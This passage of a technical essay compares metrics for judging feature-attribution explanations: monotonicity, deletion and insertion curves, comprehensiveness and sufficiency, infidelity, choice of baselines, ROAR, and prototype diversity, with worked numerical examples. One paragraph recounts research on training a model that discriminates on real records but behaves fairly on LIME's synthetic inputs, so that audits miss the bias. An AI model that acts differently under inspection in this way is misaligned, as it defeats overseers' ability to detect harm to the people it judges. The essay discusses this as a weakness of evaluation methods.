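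The objection doesn't fully explain integrated gradients' poor result, because the method still comes last when the replacement is zero, its own baseline. The low rank comes from its score for *x*₂. Setting *x*₂ to zero changes the output by only 0.034, because the terms *x*₂ and −*x*₃ sin(*x*₂) disappear together and nearly cancel. Integrated gradients instead moves all the features up from zero at once, and at the start of that path *x*₃ is too small to cancel much. It therefore attributes 0.30 to *x*₂ and −0.27 to *x*₃. That is a reasonable way to divide a shared effect, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when *x*₂ alone changes.

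Expected error suits an analyst who can verify only one field on a form and wants to know which missing value would cause the most error. A lender writing an adverse action notice needs a different measure, one whose shares add up to the total.

### One news excerpt

The paper's other attribution experiment uses a neural network that sorts news excerpts from AG News, a standard collection, by topic with 89% accuracy on test data. For a single excerpt, about an alleged coup plot in Equatorial Guinea, monotonicity was 0.00 for saliency, 0.35 for input times gradient and 0.20 for integrated gradients. Saliency was nearly perfect on the test function, but its ranking of features in this excerpt had no relation to the expected errors.

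Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez infer that integrated gradients found the most important group of words for this excerpt but did not rank the individual words accurately. They base the claim about the group on effective complexity, the number of words that must stay fixed.

One excerpt can't show which method ranks words better in news text, though it can refute a general claim, such as that saliency always ranks features well. The differences here are also small for the number of words involved. All three methods gave some importance to 25 words and punctuation marks, and about one in twelve random orderings of 25 items would score at least as far from zero as 0.35. The paper reports random attributions as a control for the test function but not for the text. News prose is also repetitive. If "coup", "plotting" and "mercenaries" each point to the same topic, hiding any one of them may barely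 change the prediction, and the order of the expected errors then depends on very small differences.

### Other tests called monotonicity

*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) had already described a different monotonicity test. The test starts from an input in which every feature has its baseline value. It then restores the features with positive attributions one at a time, from least to most important, and records the probability of the predicted class, which should rise throughout. The paper's toolkit, AI Explainability 360, implements the test, and according to the toolkit's *Metrics* page it returns only true or false.

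Passing the test is weak evidence that an attribution ranks features correctly. Suppose three features independently add 1, 2 and 3 points to a score. The score rises with each feature added, whatever the order, so an attribution that ranks them in reverse passes. On the test function, with the output used in place of the probability, all three attributions pass although they order *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₂ differently. The test can detect a wrong sign, when the explanation gives positive importance to a feature that lowers the score.

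Arya and colleagues' monotonicity metric restores features cumulatively, whereas Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez's hides one feature at a time and puts it back before hiding the next. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) understates this difference by describing the Nguyen version as the same idea with uncertainty in place of probability. Quantus lists the two separately, as "Monotonicity-Arya" and "Monotonicity-Nguyen".

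#### The share of steps in the right order

XAI-Bench, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, restores features cumulatively but starts with the most important. If the ranking is good, each restored feature should change the output less than the one before it. The score is the share of neighbouring pairs in which the changes are in the right order. The paper's text accordingly counts the pairs in which the earlier change is larger, but its printed formula counts those in which the earlier change is smaller or equal.

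Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry (2024) reprint the formula with that inequality in *BEExAI*, a benchmark for models of tabular data, but the code behaves differently again. According to the comment above BEExAI's monotonicity function, features go in from the least important, whereas the code adds the most important first. The code also records how far the output still is from the full prediction, so a large improvement appears as a large negative change, and the inequality happens to end up the right way round. However, the first number it records is the output at the baseline, when it should be the distance from that output to the full prediction.

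In one example, three features add 5, 3 and 1 points to an output that starts at 0. With the features in the correct order, the code records 0, 4, 1 and 0. These values change by 4, −3 and −1, so the first comparison fails and the second succeeds.

| Version | Score for the correct order | Score for the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of Liu and colleagues | 1 | 0 |
| Printed formula | 0 | 1 |
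| BEExAI code | 0.5 | 0 |

Anyone who implements the printed formula literally will prefer the worst explanation to the best one.

BEExAI also averages outputs over all inputs before it counts steps. On the Diamonds dataset, which has nine features, that leaves eight comparisons for a sample of 1,000 diamonds. The published scores fit this: each run's score would be a multiple of 1/8, so the average over five runs would be a multiple of 1/40, and every published score is. A method could therefore rank features badly for many individual diamonds and still score well if the average curve has the right shape.

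The results on Diamonds give reason to doubt the score. For the neural network, DeepLift (a method that compares the network's activations with those for a reference input) came first with 0.975, and saliency came second with 0.875. But saliency came last on faithfulness correlation, which compares the summed attributions of random groups of features with the effect of removing each group. It scored 0.302 on that metric, while the other five methods scored between 0.728 and 0.884.

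*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) attributes its monotonicity metric to XAI-Bench, but computes each feature's contribution by removing only that feature from the full input. This makes the metric similar to the Nguyen metric, except that it compares only adjacent features in the ranking.

"Monotonicity" also refers to other measures, so a monotonicity score reported without its formula is close to meaningless. *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2022) uses the name for a correlation between predictions and importance scores, also known as PP correlation. Subhash and colleagues describe a consistency test by Lundberg and Lee that compares two models. If removing a feature affects one model more than the other, the feature's attribution should be higher for that model, so the test evaluates the explanation method rather than a single explanation.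 *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) gives an inequality between the model's outputs for two inputs, one of which is at least as large as the other in every feature. The inequality includes no attributions, so as printed it can't distinguish a good explanation from a bad one.

### Correlating attributions with single-feature effects

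David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a test in 2018 that has the same aim under another name, faithfulness. They designed it for self-explaining networks, whose features come with explicit coefficients, and Subhash and colleagues report that it removes a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. Arya and colleagues adapted it to ordinary classifiers. They replace one feature by its baseline value, note the probability of the predicted class, restore the feature, and go on to the next. The score is minus the correlation between the attributions and these probabilities. It is high when removing the features with larger attributions leaves lower probabilities. (The AIX360 documentation describes the removal as incremental, which would be another test.)

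This is Pearson's correlation, which uses sizes and signs, while Spearman's uses only ranks. On the test function, with features replaced by zero and the output again used in place of a probability, it is 0.92 for saliency, 1.00 for input times gradient and 0.92 for integrated gradients. Spearman's gave 0.81, 0.94 and 0.71 for the same replacements, so the gap between saliency and integrated gradients disappears. Integrated gradients gets some sizes wrong but correctly shows that *x*₃ lowers the output, which raises its Pearson correlation.

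Mishandling signs can also make the score misleading. The formula that Liu and colleagues print drops the sign of each feature's effect but keeps the sign of its attribution. When features are replaced with zero, this lowers the score for input times gradient from 1.00 to 0.08, because its correct attribution of −0.53 for *x*₃ is compared with an effect of +0.53.

Their version also averages the model's output over the replacement values before comparing it with the original output. The applicant's income of $40,000 is exactly in the middle of the assumed range, so random replacements raise her score as often as they lower it, and the average stays at 3. Income therefore has no effect by this measure, even though its expected squared error is 48. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez avoid this cancellation by averaging the losses, which is probably the best reason to prefer their formula.

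### Ties, interactions and duplicates

The formulas treat ties differently. Spearman's correlation gives tied features the same rank, which kept saliency a hundredth short of a perfect score and raised every method's score for *x*₄ and *x*₅. In the share-of-steps score, the order of tied features depends on the sorting routine. If a dataset ends with ten ignored features, they produce nine pairs of equal steps. The printed formula of Liu and colleagues counts all nine as successes because it accepts equality, while the TrustyAI version requires a strict difference and counts them all as failures.

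Interactions between features make the tests even less reliable, especially the cumulative ones. Suppose a lender's model subtracts half a point for a large unexplained deposit, but adds two points if there is a deposit and a payslip that explains it. An applicant with both scores 1.5. Removing the payslip lowers her score by 2 points and removing the deposit lowers it by 1.5, so an attribution that ranks the payslip first is correct by either single-feature test. The Arya test restores the deposit first, which lowers the score from 0 to −0.5, so it returns false. Arya and colleagues say that the probability should rise if the features are independent, but the true-or-false result doesn't indicate whether they are.

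In the share-of-steps score, a feature's step can depend entirely on its place in the order. In the test function, restoring *x*₃ before *x*₂ changes nothing because sin(0) is 0, but restoring it after *x*₂ lowers the output by 0.526. The single-feature tests compare against the complete input, so the order can't affect them, but they count shared effects more than once. For example, they attribute a total of 3.5 points to the payslip and the deposit when the score is only 1.5.

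Single-feature tests fail when one feature duplicates another's effect. A fraud model might add 1 point if the card is abroad, the device is new, or both, and 0.3 points if it is night. When all three conditions hold, hiding either of the first two features changes nothing, because the other still triggers the point. Both the Nguyen metric and the single-feature correlation would therefore favour ranking time of day first. Non-sensitivity would count any importance given to the card's location or the new device as an error, although together they contribute most of the score. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe non-sensitivity as a check on whether the model depends on a feature at all, but the formula checks only whether the model depends on it at this input, with everything else fixed.

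The cumulative tests detect the duplicates but score them oddly. The order location, device, night gives steps of 1, 0 and 0.3, so only one of the two pairs is in the right order. The order location, night, device gives steps of 1, 0.3 and 0, which is a perfect score, even though it puts one of two interchangeable features at the top and the other at the bottom. Liu and colleagues still recommend their cumulative score over the single-feature one when features are correlated. This is partly justified, because the cumulative score at least registers the point that the two features share. They also acknowledge that both scores measure each feature against only one set of other features, which can make them unreliable for highly nonlinear models.

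Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that most perturbation-based metrics don't account for nonlinear interactions, and advise users to score a random explanation as a control. This control would quickly expose the error in the printed share-of-steps formula, because random orders would score better than correct ones. It wouldn't expose the duplicate problem, where single-feature scores are orderly and repeatable but wrong about what drives the decision. Detecting that problem requires a model whose behaviour is known in advance. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) provides a benchmark that tests attribution methods against specific behaviours, including interactions, effects that cancel out and outputs that jump. Running the metric on a few such models first would show which of these behaviours it handles incorrectly.

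## Testing attributions by removing or keeping features

Hiding one feature at a time fails when another feature is enough to keep the score high, as with the card's location and the new device in the fraud model. Hiding both lowers the score, so changing several features together can reveal reasons that single-feature tests miss. But the evaluator then has to choose which features to group, and the more features change at once, the less the input resembles the model's training data.

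### Deletion and insertion curves

Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced two widely used tests for image classifiers in *RISE* (2018). Deletion works like this:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Replace the top pixel with its baseline value, run the model, and record its output for the predicted class.
3. Replace the next pixel as well, and continue until nothing of the original image remains.
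4. Plot the output against the number of pixels removed and measure the area under the curve.

A good attribution makes the output drop early, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an image that consists only of baseline values and restores the pixels, most important first, so a larger area is better. For an input *x* with *d* features and a model *f*, the two areas are sums over *i* from 1 to *d*:

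Deletion = Σᵢ *f*(*x* with its top *i* features replaced)

Insertion = Σᵢ *f*(*x* with all but its top *i* features replaced)

Petsiuk and colleagues argued that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness because they cannot tell whether the highlighted pixels caused the model's decision. Computing the curves requires only the model and the ranking.

However, the shape of an attribution map affects both scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, where they restore useful secondary details sooner. The paper favors deletion, which starts from the real image, over insertion, which starts from a black image far from any real one.

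Some researchers now use the deletion and insertion curves as training targets. *Learn to Rank* (2026) describes an attribution method that learns to produce rankings that score well on both tests. Its high scores are then weak evidence that it is faithful more broadly, because training would raise them even if the tests were flawed.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the usual tests come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark by Jay DeYoung and colleagues for models that give snippets of a text as their reasons. If *r* is the set of words in the explanation and *p* is the probability of the predicted class, then:

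Comprehensiveness = *p*(whole text) − *p*(text without *r*)

Sufficiency = *p*(whole text) − *p*(*r* alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, but so is low sufficiency, despite the name, because it means the words nearly reproduce the prediction by themselves.

Suppose a classifier labels the review "We loved this slow film" as positive. All the probabilities here are invented:

| Text given to the classifier | Probability of "positive" |
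|---|---|
| We loved this slow film | 0.90 |
| We this slow film | 0.20 |
| loved | 0.97 |
| We loved this slow | 0.84 |
| film | 0.52 |
| We watched this slow film | 0.45 |

An explanation that picks "loved" has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.97 = −0.07. The sufficiency is negative because the rest of the review, especially "slow", lowered the probability. An explanation that picks "film" has a comprehensiveness of 0.06 and a sufficiency of 0.38, which is worse on both measures.

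The last row shows a problem with the first result. Deleting "loved" leaves "We this slow film", which is ungrammatical. Replacing "loved" with "watched" keeps the sentence normal, and the probability falls by 0.45 instead of 0.70. The other 0.25 might come from the broken grammar, or "watched" might itself push the probability up a little, and we can't tell which from the outputs.

### Random groups and infidelity

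The tests so far let the attribution decide what to remove. Faithfulness correlation draws groups of features at random instead. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define it as

corr( Σᵢ *aᵢ*, *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with the group at baseline) )

where the sum covers the features in one group, *aᵢ* is the attribution of feature *i*, and the correlation runs over many groups of the same size. With groups of one feature, this is the single-feature correlation from the previous section.

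The number of features hidden at once can determine the result. In the fraud model, all three conditions together score 1.3, and a reasonable attribution gives 0.5 each to the card's location and the new device and 0.3 to the time of night. Hiding each feature alone lowers the score by 0, 0 and 0.3 respectively, so the correlation between the attributions and the drops in score is −1, the worst possible. Hiding location and device together lowers the score by 1, and hiding either of the other two pairs lowers it by 0.3, so the correlation becomes +1.

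There are also too many groups of features to test them all. Twenty features have 15,504 groups of five, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a random sample of groups may give an inaccurate estimate. Adding up attributions also assumes that the features' effects add up. *Less is More* (2025) makes this point about a closely related correlation, but also reports its own method's score on that correlation.

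Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises errors in size that a correlation ignores. Sarpong and Commey give the formula:

Infidelity = E[ ( *I*·*a* − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)) )² ]

*I* is a randomly drawn list of amounts to subtract from the features, and *I*·*a* multiplies each amount by that feature's attribution and adds up the results. The attribution must therefore be a rate per unit. Saliency already is one, but integrated gradients gives a total for each feature, which the evaluator has to divide by the feature's distance from its baseline. The refused loan applicant's score is three times her income minus the square of her debt. Her debt is $30,000 above its baseline, so its attribution of −9 becomes −3 for each $10,000.

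| Cut in her debt | Actual rise in score | Rise predicted by saliency | Rise predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| $1,000 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Integrated gradients scores better with large cuts, and saliency with small ones. More generally, the way the disturbance *I* is drawn determines which attribution scores best. Yeh and colleagues showed that for any fixed way of drawing *I*, a least-squares formula gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity.

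### A lost reason or a strange input

After any of these removals, the output can fall because the model lost something it relied on, or because the input is now out-of-distribution (unlike the training data) and nobody knows how the model should behave on it. A model may also respond to a blank region as if it had content. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) reports that completely black inputs can produce high confidence.

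Someone could exploit this deliberately. Sarpong and Commey recount that Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how to train a model that discriminates on real records but not on the unrealistic ones LIME generates, so that LIME's explanations don't reveal the discrimination. The same trick could defeat a removal test that produces similarly unrealistic records.

#### Eleven ways to blank out an image

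The most detailed study of the problem is *Back to the Baseline* by Picard, Boissin and colleagues, a manuscript from June 2024 that appeared online in December 2025. They generated about 14,000 explanations for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 6,000 for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. Both models classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

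They then ran deletion and insertion with up to 11 baselines. Some fill the removed pixels with one colour, such as black or the dataset's average colour. Others fill them with random noise, shuffle them around the image or within a small area, or scramble the image's spatial frequencies. If deletion measured only the quality of the attributions, the ranking of the methods would stay much the same whichever baseline was used.

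The ranking of methods changed a great deal with the baseline on both models. A researcher could therefore make a preferred method look better by choosing a baseline that suits it. Insertion rankings were much more stable on ResNet50 and somewhat less so on the transformer.

The stability of insertion turned out to be a bad sign, because on average 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was far out of distribution. Picard and colleagues measured this by the distance, in the network's internal representation, between each altered image and the nearest training image. Insertion therefore mostly rewards attributions that quickly make a strange image recognisable. Most of the deletion score comes from steps at which the image is still fairly normal.

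#### The same problem in a linear model

The baseline matters even in a linear model. For example, if a model computes 3*a* + *b* and the input has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, the output is 8. Saliency ranks *a* first because its weight is larger, while input times gradient ranks *b* first because it contributes 5 of the 8.

If removal means setting a feature to zero, removing *b* first gives outputs of 3 and then 0, for a deletion score of 3. Removing *a* first gives 5 and 0, for a score of 5, so input times gradient wins. If *b* is typically about 4 and removal means setting it to 4, removing *b* first gives 7 and 4, for a score of 11, while removing *a* first gives 5 and 4, for a score of 9, so saliency wins. The replacement value changes the winner here, as it did for the test function.

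Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. When removing a feature means setting it to zero, input times gradient, integrated gradients, RISE and occlusion (which removes one part of the input at a time) give the best rankings. When removal means adding random noise between 0 and 1, they claim that saliency gives the best ranking, but their proof gets the direction wrong. The noise is positive on average, so it raises the output most where the weight is largest, whereas a ranking scores better on deletion when the output falls. In the example, saliency's order disturbs *a* first and gives average outputs of 9.5 and 10, which is worse than the 8.5 and 10 from disturbing *b* first. The best ranking still depends on the replacement, so their broader conclusion holds.

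#### Choosing a better baseline

Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes information from an image but keeps it similar to the training data. No existing baseline did both. Those that lowered the network's outputs most also moved the image furthest from the training data.

Filling the gap with a realistic picture from a generative model can put back the feature the evaluator wants to remove. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution highlights the snow and deletion removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a wintry scene. If the attribution highlights the dog instead, the generative model may replace the dog with snow, which gives the classifier more evidence for a husky.

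Their own remedy is a separate baseline image for each model. An optimiser adjusts the image until every unit in the network's second-to-last layer is as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives no information. The optimiser also keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the dataset's average, which makes the result more like a natural image. This baseline balanced removing information with staying close to the training data better than existing baselines did.

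The new baseline was partly bound to give a better balance, because an image that silences the second-last layer also lowers the outputs that Picard and colleagues used to measure removal. A better balance doesn't show that the new baseline ranks attribution methods correctly. To show that, they would need models whose reasons are already known. They also note that the optimiser may not find the best image.

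Another proposal, symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score. Stefan Blücher and colleagues proposed it in 2024 and found that it made rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues tested it with 12 attribution methods and 10 baselines, including ones that remove more information, and the rankings still changed.

Subtracting can also hide a disagreement between the two scores. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) scores a method called BiCAM this way on ImageNet. BiCAM beats another method, AGCAM, overall (0.382 to 0.369), but AGCAM does better on deletion alone, where lower is better (0.161 to 0.165).

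Sarpong and Commey are less strict about baselines. They think each baseline answers a different question, and that researchers go wrong only if they hide their choice or claim that one answer is canonical. This works for loan decisions, where someone might really want to compare an applicant with one who narrowly passed. It is less convincing for images, since hardly anyone wants to compare a picture of a goldfish with a grey rectangle. When no baseline corresponds to a real question, a ranking that holds under only one of them isn't very useful.

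### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution called remove and retrain, or ROAR. They blank out the features that an attribution method ranks highest, train a new model on the altered data, and measure its accuracy. They compare this with the accuracy of a model retrained after the same share of features is blanked out at random. Retraining ensures that the altered inputs resemble the data the model was trained on. If accuracy falls much further than it does after random removal, the missing features probably held information that the remaining features lacked. A companion test, keep and retrain, keeps only the top-ranked features and measures whether a new model can still learn from them.

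Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez object that this describes the data and not the original model. In the earlier loan example, where a payslip column duplicates income but the model uses only income, a faithful attribution ranks income first. After someone removes income and retrains, the new model learns to use the payslip, and its accuracy doesn't fall. ROAR would therefore give the faithful attribution a low score. An attribution that ranked both columns at the top would score better, even though the original model ignores the payslip.

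The objection is correct for any claim about why a particular model refused a particular applicant, but there is still a case for ROAR. Without retraining, an evaluator may not be able to tell whether a model does worse because it lost information or because the inputs are unfamiliar. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it explicitly controls for this. Some people also want to learn about the data rather than the model. A biologist who uses a model to find out which measurements carry information about a disease may care little which of two equivalent measurements the model used.

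Retraining doesn't make the test stable, however. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, notes that ROAR can rank methods differently when the evaluator removes the least important features first instead of the most important. The retrained model may also learn from the removal itself. If removal leaves a bird-shaped hole in every picture of a bird, the model can identify the class from the hole. Each point on a ROAR curve also requires training a new model, so researchers have mostly used ROAR on a small scale.

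### Making the altered inputs normal for the model

A less drastic option is to fine-tune the model once, before anyone explains it, on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle gaps. Andreas Madsen and colleagues did this for language models in 2024. Unlike ROAR, this training doesn't depend on the explanation being tested, and it produces only one new model. The objection about explaining the wrong model goes away only if people use the fine-tuned model instead of the original.

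In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to a model's initial training. Their company, Guide Labs, built Steerling-8B, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, a "missing" marker replaces a random share of the words, from none to all. To test a word's importance later, the evaluator replaces it with the same marker and measures how far the output score falls.

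Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution. "Agreement" means that the attribution predicts the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. "Validity" means that the model was trained on that kind of change. Masking words at random during training helps with validity, but only if the random gaps resemble the ones in the test. Removing every word of praise from a review and nothing else, for example, creates a pattern that random masking rarely produces.

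Masking doesn't guarantee agreement when features duplicate each other, even in a model that is used to gaps. The small scores of two interchangeable words would still add up to less than the effect of removing both.

The approach also doesn't help with models already in use. According to the company's own benchmarks, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average performance of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

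For ordinary language models, researchers have mostly changed the removal method instead. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves all the words in place but stops the rest of the model from attending to some of them, up to 20% of the context. This avoids having to choose a replacement word, but it assumes that the model behaves normally when it can't attend to part of its context, which standard training doesn't guarantee.

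*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) corrects a bias in "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In these versions, an attribution score between 0 and 1 sets the probability of keeping each word (for sufficiency) or removing it (for comprehensiveness). The evaluator then measures how far the model's next-word probabilities move. The bias arises because a method with generally higher scores keeps more words in the sufficiency test and may do better for that reason alone.

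Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.64, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.04. Both rank the words identically, but the first keeps 2 words on average and the second keeps 1.36. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power makes the averages match. In this example, a power of 0.5 turns the second set of scores into the first. They repeat the comparison for many target averages, so that the result doesn't depend on a single one.

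The Grad-ELLM paper tests the correction on Llama and Mistral models. Its own attribution method did well on comprehensiveness, but no method was consistently best on sufficiency. The correction makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't make the inputs more normal, because in any one trial each word is still either fully present or replaced by zeros. The test therefore assumes that the model handles zeros sensibly.

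For images, *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) computes replacement noise separately for each picture, to keep the altered picture as close to the training distribution as possible. In its insertion test, simple occlusion overtakes the new masks once about 60% of the pixels have been restored. The method assumes that noise adapted to a picture doesn't preserve information about it. Picard and colleagues doubt this assumption for any image-dependent replacement, which is why they chose a single baseline image for each model.

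Even with normal inputs, all these tests measure only the model's output. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* points out that a model can reach the right answer on an altered image through a different internal route than it used on the original. An evaluator has to look inside the model to see which route it took.

### Settings to report with a score

Nobody can reproduce a removal score or compare it with others without knowing its settings. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, but even one of their own examples omits some settings. It reports an insertion score of 0.74 for integrated gradients on an image classifier and specifies a blurred baseline for computing the attribution. It doesn't say which baseline the insertion test used or how many pixels it restored at a time.

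The baseline needs a full description, including whether it is the same for every input. "Noise" alone is too vague, because it could mean adding noise to a pixel or replacing the pixel with noise. If the baseline or the groups of features are random, the report also needs the number of draws and the random seeds.

Tests differ in how many features they change at each step and where they stop. *What Helps—and What Hurts* removes all 196 patches of an image one by one. Features that change in the same step count as tied, so larger steps hide mistakes in the order. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* stops after a fifth of the context, so a method that ranks the most important words correctly and the rest at random could still do well.

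The measured output might be a probability, the raw score behind it (the logit), or the whole distribution over next words. This choice can change how important a feature appears. With two classes, if removing a feature halves the logit from 8 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.97% to 98.2%.

The sign of an attribution matters most when some features count against the prediction. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from text, separates signed from absolute attributions. By its account, removing words should lower the probability only when their attributions are positive. In the film review, "slow" lowers the probability of "positive". An evaluator who ranks words by absolute size may remove "slow" early, and the probability will rise. The deletion test counts that rise as a failure, although the attribution was right about "slow". Evaluators should therefore report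 whether they ranked features by signed or absolute values, and whether they placed features with negative attributions last or left them out of the test.

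## Scoring sets of examples for representativeness and diversity

Removal tests need importance scores, which a set of examples doesn't have. If the bank shows the refused applicant three other applicants it refused, there is no top-ranked feature to delete. But an evaluator can still run the model on those three applicants and measure how much they differ from one another.

For a long time, hardly anyone scored sets of examples for representativeness or diversity. The survey *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) found no methods for evaluating example-based explanations. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed two scores the same year and knew of no earlier ones, but Mothilal, Sharma and Tan had already published scores for sets of counterfactuals in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*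 (2019).

For a prediction *y*\* and a set of *N* examples, the two scores from 2020 are:

Non-representativeness = (1/*N*) Σ *ℓ*(*y*\*, *f*(*x*))

Diversity = (1/2*N*) Σ *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The first sum averages the loss *ℓ* between the prediction being explained and the model's prediction on each example, so lower is better. The second adds up the distance *d* between every pair of different examples. It counts each pair twice, once in each order, and the 2 in the formula cancels this.

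Non-representativeness is a proxy for faithfulness because the applicant will assume that the bank's model treats the people in the examples as it treats her. If it doesn't, she will misunderstand the model. Diversity is a proxy for broadness because a pattern that holds across very different applicants applies widely. Simplicity is measured by the number of examples, since fewer are easier to take in.

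The bank's formula (three times income minus the square of debt, with both in tens of thousands of dollars) gives the applicant a score of 3. The table compares two sets of refused applicants, using squared difference as the loss and straight-line distance as *d*.

| Set | Income and debt, in thousands of dollars | Model's scores | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copies of her | 41 and 30, 40 and 31, 39 and 29 | 3.30, 2.39, 3.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
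| Varied | 20 and 15, 50 and 35, 60 and 40 | 3.75, 2.75, 2.00 | 0.54 | 3.15 |

The near-copies are more representative, and the varied set is more diverse. This conflict disappears if the bank wants to explain the refusal rather than the exact score. The model refuses all six people, so both sets then have a non-representativeness of zero, and the varied set is better because it is more diverse.

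An evaluator should compare a counterfactual with the prediction it is supposed to reach, rather than with the prediction being explained. The accepted applicant with a debt of $20,000 scores 8 and the refused applicant scores 3, so comparing their scores gives a loss of 25, even though the bank shows the accepted applicant because her outcome differs.

Even a perfect non-representativeness score doesn't mean the examples share a reason. The bank gives a score of 0 to someone with no income and no debt, so it refuses him too. He would count as fully representative of refusals, although debt isn't why he was refused.

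### Six prototypes for each digit

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tested their scores on Rotated MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits turned to different angles. They trained a convolutional network that reached 92% accuracy on test images, then used three methods to select six prototypes for each of the ten digits. They averaged the scores over the digits.

| Method | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
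|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

K-medoids is a clustering method that Leonard Kaufman and Peter Rousseeuw described in 1987. It chooses a fixed number of points from the dataset to minimize the total distance from every point to its nearest chosen point. In a large dataset, the chosen points tend to be in the middle of crowded regions, because a few odd cases add little to the total.

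MMD-critic, which Been Kim, Rajiv Khanna and Oluwasanmi Koyejo published in 2016, chooses prototypes to resemble the dataset as a whole. It measures the mismatch between the two with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) explains the squared MMD as the average similarity among the prototypes, minus twice the average similarity between prototypes and data, plus the average similarity among the data. MMD-critic starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the point that lowers the squared MMD most.

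ProtoDash extends MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, describe a procedure that works like this:

1. Compute each candidate's average similarity to the data, and choose the candidate with the highest.
2. Give the chosen prototype the weight that makes it match the data best.
3. For each remaining candidate, take its average similarity to the data and subtract its similarity to every chosen prototype, multiplied by that prototype's weight.
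4. Add the candidate with the largest result, recalculate all the weights without letting any go below zero, and repeat from step 3.

The weights can change which images get chosen. Suppose there are five images of the digit 4. Four have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Every image has a similarity of 1 to itself. The average similarity to all five images is 0.70 for each of the four and 0.28 for the fifth, so both methods choose one of the four first.

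ProtoDash gives that image a weight of 0.70. For another of the four ordinary images, step 3 leaves 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.14. For the odd image, it leaves 0.28 − 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.21, so ProtoDash adds the odd image and sets the weights to 0.68 and 0.21. MMD-critic picks a second ordinary image instead, because that gives a squared discrepancy of 0.12, while the odd image would give 0.19. MMD-critic doesn't weight its prototypes, so the odd image would make up half of them but only a fifth of the data.

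This may be why ProtoDash was both more diverse and less representative on the digits. But k-medoids would also choose the odd image here, because in such a small dataset, leaving it out would add a lot to the total distance that the method minimizes. The methods could therefore rank differently on other data.

Neither score uses ProtoDash's weights. If the model's loss is 0.02 on the ordinary image and 1.5 on the odd one, the unweighted average is 0.76 and the weighted average is 0.37. A reader who sees the weights knows that the odd image is a minor case, so the unweighted score probably underrates ProtoDash.

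#### What the losses could mean

The paper doesn't name the loss behind these figures. For a single run, it can't be the share of the 60 prototypes that the model gets wrong, because no multiple of 1/60 rounds to 0.04. If the loss is cross-entropy, as the paper suggests elsewhere, the scores correspond to typical probabilities of 96% for K-medoids, 74% for MMD-critic and 50% for ProtoDash.

Those typical values might not describe any actual image. Five prototypes that the model classifies with full confidence, plus one for which it gives the right digit a probability of only 1.5%, would also average 0.70. A set of six images the model is unsure about can therefore get the same score as a set with one badly misclassified image, although the two sets would teach a reader very different things.

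#### The digit 4

K-medoids chose 4s with an open top and fairly thin strokes. Someone who saw only these might conclude that the network looks for those two features. The other methods' prototypes included thicker strokes and different styles, and one of MMD-critic's had a closed top. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that K-medoids suggests the most faithful rules, but that these rules are too narrow to generalise.

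"Most faithful" needs a qualification. The network may well label open, thin 4s as 4, but the K-medoids set can also lead a reader to conclude, falsely, that the network requires an open top. Non-representativeness can't detect this mistake because it measures only the examples in the set, and the closed 4s that would refute the conclusion are missing.

ProtoDash's prototypes also suggested that the network may mistake a 7 for a 2, or a 4 for a 5. Such images would help a developer understand why accuracy stops at 92%, but images that the network misclassifies raise non-representativeness.

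### A score that grows with the set

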